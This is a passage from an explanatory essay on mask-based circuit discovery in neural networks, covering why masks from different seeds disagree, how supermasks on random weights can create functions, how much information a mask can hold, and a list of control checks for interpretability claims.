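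The masks are probably more alike than these figures suggest, because an intersection of 20 masks drops any connection that even one run leaves out. Closing either of the two IOI masks in the full model also cut accuracy to about 46%, which is close to guessing, even though more than 90% of the other mask's connections were still open. If the masks were independent routes, the other one should have kept working, unless the remaining open connections interfered with it. The small shared part seems to matter a great deal, since the 11 connections common to 20 masks still gave over 90% accuracy when run alone.

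Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. If each connection adds its own contribution to the output, a network with tens of thousands of connections has so many subsets that some very different ones must add up to nearly the same total. These subsets all produce the right answer as long as it scores highest by a clear margin. In a transformer, however, contributions add up this way only approximately.

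Bayat Makou tested whether the differences between the circuits for copying rare and common tokens affect what they compute. Some connections appeared in the circuit for only one level of token frequency. Adding these to the shared core improved accuracy on the other levels by 81% to 97% as much as on their own level, so they weren't specialised. Connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. As a check, Bayat Makou repeated the analysis on small transformers that used different components for two rules, and it detected a difference in function.

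The replies don't all agree. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis within defensible limits and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. The two studies changed different things, so both results may be right. The only way to tell whether two different masks do the same job is to run each on the other's inputs.

### Whether the dataset has one mechanism

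Comparing seeds assumes that the network handles all the prompts in the same way. If it doesn't, every seed might return the same mask, and that mask would still combine several mechanisms.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* demonstrated this with a mixed dataset. Half of the prompts were additions. The other half listed objects and the boxes that held them, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and ended with a question about what was in one of the boxes. The paper scored the connections of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters by integrated gradients and kept the top 5%.

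| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture has a high faithfulness score on both tasks, although the separate circuits show that the tasks rely on different connections. All but 2% of its connections were in at least one of the two separate circuits. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

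The same can happen within one task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the difficulty or the subject matter, and tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another. Across three models, they tested 136 pairs of variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Transfer in one direction could mean that one circuit contains the other, or that two distinct mechanisms partly overlap.

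The three connections that Chen and colleagues found also look less necessary once the task is split. Removing them from the researchers' existing IOI masks cut average accuracy to 52.3%. When the researchers excluded them from a new search on all IOI prompts together, they found no mask with accuracy above 80%. When they searched separately on each of the two name orders, they found small masks that performed well without these connections.

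The data-driven method adds a grouping step before the search for circuits:

1. Score every connection on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these long lists of marks to 20 numbers per example, and sort the examples into groups with similar numbers.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

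On a mixture of IOI and sequence-copying prompts in GPT-2 small, the method formed seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. For the seven pairs of variants that didn't transfer in either direction, it mostly put the two variants in different groups. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits clearly worked on different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. Random groups gave a clear division in only two pairs.

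For the other 129 pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. In the tests within a task, the researchers also set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic choice produced too many. They treat the groups as hypotheses. The scores come from derivatives on single examples, which are noisy, so the grouping can miss a real difference or reflect noise. Training a separate mask on each group and testing it on the others would be a sensible check.

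### A procedure for comparing masks

1. Train at least five masks that differ only in the seed, and at least ten if you intend to name particular units. A unit that stays open in ten runs out of ten could still have a true rate as low as 74%, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. With five runs the figure is 55%, and with 20 it is 86%.
2. Score every mask on test prompts, and set aside the runs that failed to train. Report how many there were.
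3. Repeat some runs on a new sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) found that resampling the data changed the circuits, and that larger models were less stable. The choice of scoring method can help. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a method called CEAP gave circuits at least as stable as those from integrated gradients and about as faithful. The researchers ran it on each sentence template separately, because different templates activated distinct circuits.
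4. For every unit, record the share of masks that keep it open. Report these shares instead of a single list of units.
5. Build three combined masks and run each one: the intersection (units open in every mask), the majority (units open in more than half) and the union (units open in at least one). In the three-unit network at λ = 0.3, the intersection is empty and fails, while the union contains units 1 and 2 and works. For Bayat Makou, majority masks over repeated runs were about 5 percentage points more accurate.
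6. Compare the overlap with chance. If each mask keeps a share p of the units, two random masks have an expected IoU of about p / (2 − p).
7. Search for an alternative on purpose. Penalise the units in the best mask, train again and see whether the new mask performs as well.
8. Close the units that appear in most masks, first singly and then together, in the otherwise intact network.
9. Test each mask on subsets of the prompts, such as different templates or levels of difficulty, and on the subsets that other masks handle well.

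What a researcher can claim then depends on how the masks disagree.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The same units are open in nearly every mask, and closing them in the full network breaks the task | The network needs these units for the task, at least with this replacement value |
| The masks differ, but their intersection performs the task alone | The shared units are sufficient, and the others are optional |
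| The masks differ, the intersection fails, and each mask works on all the prompts | The network can perform the task in several ways, and each mask is *a* circuit for the task, not *the* circuit |
| Closing any one frequent unit does nothing, but closing several breaks the task | The group is necessary, and its members can replace one another |
| The masks agree, but parts of the shared mask matter only for some prompts | The task probably involves more than one mechanism and needs splitting |
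| The masks differ and their test losses vary widely | None about individual units until training is more reliable |

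## Checking whether the mask found a function or created one

A mask may perform a function that the intact network never performs, even if the search returns the same faithful mask for every seed. Researchers have trained masks over random, untrained weights and obtained working image classifiers. Those weights held no function to find, so the mask search must have created it. A search over a trained network works the same way, and we can't tell from the mask's score whether the search found a function or created one.

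### The case that a mask only removes

A gate that is either open or closed can't strengthen a weight, reverse its sign or add a connection, and every weight left open keeps the value ordinary training gave it. Csordás and colleagues binarise their gates for this reason. On this view, anything the masked network can do must already have been in the original.

Cao and colleagues call their masks a "subtractive" probe, in contrast to a classifier that adds new weights.

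However, the intact network used the weights the mask keeps together with the ones it removes. Suppose a signal x passes through two layers, each with two parallel connections. The weights are 4 and −2 in the first layer and 6 and −3 in the second.

| Open in layer 1 | Open in layer 2 | Signal between the layers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 6 and −3 | 2x | 6x |
| −2 | −3 | −2x | 6x |
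| 4 | 6 | 4x | 24x |
| 4 | −3 | 4x | −12x |

The mask in the second row closes half of the gates and still matches the intact network's output on every input, but its signal between the layers has the opposite sign. The last two masks produce functions that the intact network doesn't perform. The 16 possible masks produce six different outputs (0, 6x, −6x, 12x, −12x and 24x) without any change to the weights. In larger networks, closing some units can also activate others that were silent, so a search can reach even more functions.

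### How choosing a subset can replace training

Suppose a task needs a connection with a strength of 0.5, and the network has only ten parallel connections with random weights between −1 and 1:

0.713, −0.482, 0.291, −0.867, 0.154, 0.538, −0.326, −0.095, 0.942, −0.619

With a gate on each of the 10 connections, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, and the strength under each mask is the sum of the weights whose gates are open.

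| Target strength | Weights left open | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.291, 0.154, 0.538, −0.482 | 0.501 |
| 0.1 | 0.713, 0.291, −0.482, −0.326, −0.095 | 0.101 |
| −0.25 | 0.713, −0.867, −0.095 | −0.249 |
| 2.6 | 0.713, 0.291, 0.154, 0.538, 0.942 | 2.638 |

The sums range from −2.389 to 2.638. They are densest near the middle, where neighbouring sums are about 0.002 apart on average, so some mask usually gives a sum within a few thousandths of any target there. There are few sums near the ends, and the closest one to 2.6 is off by 0.038. Each extra connection doubles the number of sums and roughly halves the gaps. Twenty connections give about a million sums, a few millionths apart in the middle.

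The gates encode the right connection strength. Picking a number between −1 and 1 to the nearest 0.002 takes about ten bits, since there are about 1,000 possibilities, and ten open-or-closed gates hold ten bits. An ordinary layer has at most one direct connection between any two neurons, but a wide network has many routes between them through intermediate neurons, and a mask can choose among those.

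Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, make a similar argument about whole networks. Let q be the probability that a given mask makes a random network good at a task, and S the number of masks. The probability that no mask works is then about

(1 − q)^S

If each mask has a one-in-a-billion chance of working, then with 30 gates, which allow about 1.07 billion masks, there is a 34% chance that none works. With 40 gates there are 1.1 trillion masks, and the chance that none works is practically zero. This calculation assumes that the masks' chances of success are independent. They aren't, because masks overlap, so it is only a rough guide. Ramanujan and colleagues offer it as intuition for extremely wide networks.

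The number of possible masks also depends on how many gates are open. Of the 1,024 masks over ten connections, 252 leave five open and only ten leave nine open. Ramanujan and colleagues got the best accuracy on small photos when they kept 30% to 70% of the random weights, which they attribute to the larger number of possible masks. Kumon and Yanaka's masks raised a translation network from 0% to 57% on one kind of sentence. Those masks kept roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers, so the search had close to the largest possible number of masks to choose from.

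### Image classifiers made from random weights

A supermask is a mask that makes a network with random, untrained weights perform a task. Zhou, Lan and colleagues came across supermasks while studying why some pruned networks train well (*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, 2019). The pruning rule they examined removes the weights that are smallest at the end of training, and many of those weights had been moving towards zero. For example, the mask sets a weight that starts at 0.30 and ends at 0.02 to 0, which is close to its trained value. Zhou and colleagues conclude that masking is a form of training.

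One experiment tested whether a mask can create a function by applying masks to networks whose weights were never trained. The first kind of mask kept the weights that, in an ordinary training run, ended large and with the same sign they started with. The second kind used gates trained by gradient descent. The table shows accuracy in percent on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on small photos in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Guessing scores about 10 on both.

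| Network | Mask from the rule | Trained mask | Trained mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no convolutional layers | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Photos, 2 convolutional layers | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Photos, 4 convolutional layers | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Photos, 6 convolutional layers | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Rescaling multiplies the open weights in each layer by one common factor to make up for the closed ones. If a fifth of the weights are open, the factor is 5. The rescaled masks therefore do slightly more than open and close gates, but even the unscaled ones perform far above chance. Zhou and colleagues also found that the masks for the two larger photo networks overfitted badly enough to need early stopping. One would expect overfitting from learning, but not from a procedure that only uncovered existing functions.

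Ramanujan and colleagues scaled this up to ImageNet, a much harder set of photos in 1,000 classes. Their method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score, keeps the 30% of weights in each layer with the highest scores, and trains only the scores. They didn't train the output layer or the normalisation layers either, so training changed only the mask. On a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, the mask kept 20.6 million weights and reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. With trained weights, the same Wide ResNet-50 reached 78.1%.

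The accuracy depends on how the random weights are chosen and on the network's width. The 73.3% came from weights that had the same size within each layer and differed only in sign, while weights drawn from a normal distribution gave 67.95%. On the small photos, a mask over a wide enough random network matched the accuracy of the same network with trained weights.

In *Parameter-Efficient Masking Networks*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022) filled all layers of the same shape with one copied set of random weights and trained a separate mask for each layer. They report that the masked layers computed different functions. Since the weights were the same, the differences could only have come from the masks.

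These studies show that a high score from a mask on frozen weights doesn't prove that the mask found an existing function. But their masks had millions of gates and were trained on tens of thousands of labelled images or more. A mask over a few hundred attention heads has far less capacity to create a new function.

### Why trained networks may be safer, and when they aren't

Csordás and colleagues give three reasons why their masks, which they trained on networks that had already learned the task, shouldn't behave like supermasks. Training adjusts a network's parts to its task, which probably leaves fewer subsets that do something radically different. Each mask also covers only part of a task that the network already performs almost perfectly, so the easiest way to score well is to keep the weights the network uses for that part. Finally, Zhou and colleagues' supermasks performed worse on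 harder tasks.

The ImageNet result weakens the third reason, since it shows that a larger network can offset the decline. The first reason is a plausible guess. The second is the strongest, but it holds only when the intact network can already do the task. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the mask's task from the network's own training examples, although they accept new tasks if the network can generalise to them.

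Outside that condition, a trained network may be an even better starting point for a mask than a random one. Mallya and colleagues (2018) produced the earlier example of an image classifier that took on new tasks through a mask. Cao and colleagues report that two groups, Zhao and colleagues and Radiya-Dixit and Wang, separately got the analogous result for pretrained language models in 2020. Both groups used masks instead of fine-tuning to teach the network new tasks.

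A trained network may therefore contain parts that are useful for a task it doesn't perform. An image classifier trained on ordinary photos has detectors for edges, textures and shapes. A mask could combine these to tell kinds of paintings apart, although the classifier has no output for paintings and was never trained to distinguish them. It would be misleading to say that the mask found a painting classifier. Saying that it made one from nothing would be misleading too, since a random network of the same size would probably have given a worse result.

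### Running the same search on random weights

One control is to train the same mask on a copy of the network with random weights, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT. They tested one copy with only the encoder reset and another with the word representations reset too. They also fine-tuned each copy to show how much unrestricted training could achieve from the same starting point.

| Task | Method | Trained BERT | Encoder reset | Everything reset |
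|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |
| Grammatical links | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Grammatical links | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Names | Mask | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |
| Names | Fine-tuning | 93.68 | 81.80 | 70.08 |

On trained BERT, the masks score within 2 to 6 points of fine-tuning, which could happen whether they find existing functions or learn new ones. The reset copies distinguish these explanations. With everything reset, fine-tuning still reaches 74.48 on grammatical links, but the mask reaches only 39.84. This kind of mask is evidently a much weaker learner than fine-tuning, so most of its 86.86 on trained BERT must depend on what BERT had learned.

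On part-of-speech tagging, the copy of BERT with only its encoder reset scores nearly as well as trained BERT because it keeps the trained word representations. With everything reset, the mask still scores 71.53, probably because each word has a different random representation, so the output classifier can learn the usual label for common words.

That classifier is a separate risk. Béna and Goodman found that retraining the whole output layer of their digit network gave excellent performance even when the recurrent weights were random. They therefore passed the signal through only five neurons before the output in their retraining measure. Before using masks to measure specialisation, they also checked that masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

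The control has to use the same kind of gates as the main experiment. The scores in the table come from masks with one gate per neuron. A mask with one gate per weight would have 768 times as many gates and might do much better on the random copy, so the table is not evidence that weight-level masks find existing functions.

A gap between trained and random weights also doesn't prove that the network performs the task. The random copy lacks everything training produced, including useful parts unrelated to the function. The image classifier from the previous example would presumably beat its random copy on paintings too.

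### When only removal tells the two apart

Lepori and colleagues repeated their analysis of two-part rules on randomly initialised networks, which had learned neither part. Mask training still found subnetworks that did better on the part they were trained for than on the other part.

Removing those subnetworks, however, reduced accuracy on both parts to chance in the random ResNet50 networks. In the random BERT networks, the remaining weights often did better on the part whose subnetwork had been removed, the opposite of what one would expect if the mask had removed the weights responsible for that part. The table counts the cases in which trained and random networks differed significantly at the 5% level.

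| Network | Cases | Differed with the mask's weights alone | Differed with the mask's weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT | 4 | 3 | 4 |

For ResNet50, running the subnetwork alone never distinguished a trained network from a random one, while the removal test did so in half of the cases. This makes sense because removal starts from the intact network, and an intact random network can't do the task to begin with. A mask search can make a subnetwork sufficient, but making the rest of the network depend on that subnetwork is much harder.

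The samples were small, so the cases without a significant difference don't show that the trained and random networks were equivalent. The control also favored the trained networks, because Lepori and colleagues chose the mask-training settings for those networks and reused them on the random ones. Choosing the settings separately for the random networks might have produced better subnetworks there.

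### Masking only half of the network

In the two-layer example at the start of this section, the mask that keeps only −2 and −3 reproduces the output 6x but reverses the sign of the signal between the layers. Masking one layer at a time reveals the change, because each masked layer gives the wrong output when paired with the other original layer. With only the first layer masked, the second layer receives −2x, multiplies it by 3 and outputs −6x. With only the second layer masked, it receives 2x, multiplies it by −3 and also outputs −6x.

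Csordás and colleagues ran this test on their trained masks by applying each mask to roughly half of a network's weights, either near the input or near the output, and leaving the rest intact. If the mask had built a new computation, the intact half would receive signals in a form it couldn't use. They tested six combinations of network and task: a transformer on the SCAN commands, a feedforward network that adds and multiplies, an image classifier, and an LSTM and two feedforward networks on double addition.

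Accuracy dropped only a little in almost every case. The exception was masking the layers near the input of the larger feedforward network (four layers of 2,000 neurons) on double addition. Even then, accuracy was far above the 1 in 10,000 expected from guessing both sums. A smaller version, with 800 neurons per layer, behaved like the other networks.

Csordás and colleagues suspect that the larger network had learned several routes to the same sums and combined their results. Masking only the early layers would remove the first half of some routes but leave the second half active, which might then produce errors. This fits their other evidence that the hidden layers of a similar network contained several subnetworks that could each add. So failure on this test may come from redundancy rather than from a function the mask created. Passing is better evidence, but only about the signals at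 the point where the masked half meets the intact one. Dividing the network at several different points would make the test more thorough.

### How much a mask can hold

The subset-sum example shows that gates can store information, and the number of gates limits how much. A mask with n open-or-closed gates holds at most n bits. If only a share p of them is open, there are fewer possible masks, and the limit is about

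n × [p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))]

| Mask | Gates | Share open | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, whole weight matrices | 72 | Any | 72 |
| GPT-2 small, heads | 144 | Any | 144 |
| GPT-2 small, Edge Pruning circuit for IOI | 32,491 | 1.2% | About 3,000 |
| CodeLlama-13B, instruction circuit | 3,872,820 | 0.03% | About 14,000 |
| BERT, neurons | 55,296 | Any | 55,296 |
| BERT, single weights | About 42 million | 1% | About 3.4 million |
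| BERT, single weights | About 42 million | Any | About 42 million |

The BERT rows use the count from Cao and colleagues, who describe all 72 matrices as 768 × 768. With the true matrix sizes, a gate on every weight would need about 85 million bits.

These limits matter relative to the amount of information in the training labels. 1,000 random yes-or-no labels contain 1,000 bits. A mask with 72 gates can't memorise them, and even the best of its 2⁷² settings would typically match no more than about 66% of the labels. A mask with 55,296 gates has enough capacity to match all of them, though the network may have no mask that does. The good scores of Cao and colleagues' 72-gate mask on parts of speech and grammatical links are therefore some of their best evidence for discovery, although the output classifier could still learn.

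The Edge Pruning circuit for IOI raises more concern because, on capacity alone, its mask could fit any pattern of answers to the training prompts. Bhaskar and colleagues used 200 of them, and choosing between two names on each takes only 200 bits, far below the mask's limit of about 3,000. Their much larger test set therefore matters, and it helps that they trained the mask to match the model's full output.

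Sparse masks can hold less information than dense ones, but their capacity still depends heavily on the number of gates. The CodeLlama circuit leaves only 1,041 connections open, yet it can hold more than four times as much information as the IOI circuit because there are so many ways to choose 1,041 connections out of 3.87 million.

### A behaviour can stop without being located there

Even if a mask passes all these tests and closing its units in the intact network makes the behaviour disappear, the behaviour isn't necessarily located in those units.

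In a hypothetical chain of units that matches a verb to its subject, unit A detects that the subject is plural, unit B copies this signal to the position of the verb, and unit C raises the score of "are". Unit D supplies a constant that every later layer needs, whatever the sentence. Closing the gate on any of the four and replacing its output with zero breaks the agreement, even though only A detects the plural and D has no particular connection with grammar. Testing on other tasks would show that D isn't specific to agreement, but it wouldn't distinguish A from B if both handle only plurals.

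Bayazit and colleagues found that removing almost entirely different sets of weights from GPT-2 suppressed the same facts.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best way to change a fact is to edit the weights in the layer where it appears to be stored. The paper located facts with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Meng and colleagues applied to the Eiffel Tower prompts, and compared the layers it identified with those where an edit most successfully replaced one fact with another. The tracing results gave no useful indication of which layer to edit, and edits elsewhere could change the fact just as well.

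For example, in the chain of units, an editor can make the network output "is" by changing C, without touching the unit that detects the plural. The edit's success is therefore poor evidence that C detects number, just as a failure after closing B is poor evidence that B does. Tracing and gating show which signals the answer depends on, while editing shows where a change can override the answer. Someone who wants to alter a behaviour should therefore test candidate edits directly, since a mask alone supports only the claim that the behaviour depends on the mask's units.

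### Checks to run

1. Run the intact network on the task. If it performs the task, train the mask on examples that it gets right, and the mask can then support a claim about something the network does. If the intact network fails, the most that a good mask shows by itself is that some subset of the frozen weights can perform the task.

2. Train the mask to match the model's own outputs wherever the model has outputs for the task. If a mask works only when the training rewards correct labels, describe it as an improvement on the network or as a possible hidden ability.

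3. Repeat the search on random weights, with the same gates, prompts and output classifier, and choose the training settings separately for the random copy. A similar score means that the original result says nothing about what the network learned. A much lower one supports the claim that the trained weights contain something useful for the task, though not yet that the network uses it that way.

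4. Shuffle the labels and train again. Score this mask on its own training examples, because random labels contain no rule that could carry over to new ones. If it fits them, the mask has room to memorise, and only scores on new prompts count. A score near chance rules out memorisation under those settings, but the mask may still have combined useful parts into a new function.

5. Choose a task that the model cannot do, with similar inputs and of similar difficulty, such as multiplication for a network trained only to add. If a mask succeeds, the method can create functions in this network, and success on the original task is weak evidence that the function was there. If it fails, creation becomes a less likely explanation for the original result. The closer the two tasks are in difficulty, the more this failure means.

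6. Find the smallest number of gates that still works, using coarse units as well as sparse masks. Success with a few dozen gates leaves little room for the search to have built anything. If only a mask over millions of weights succeeds, the function may be finely spread through the network or the search may have assembled it, and the number of gates can't settle which.

7. Close the mask's units in the intact network, and apply the mask to only half of the layers. Selective damage to the task supports the claim that the network depends on these units, and a working half-masked network suggests that the signals have kept their original form. If the remaining units still perform the task, the network may simply have a spare route.

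8. Use the mask to predict something new about the intact network. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit implied that very long lists would cause mistakes, and the full model made them. When such a prediction comes true, the researcher can say that the mask describes a computation the network carries out, at least on the inputs tested.
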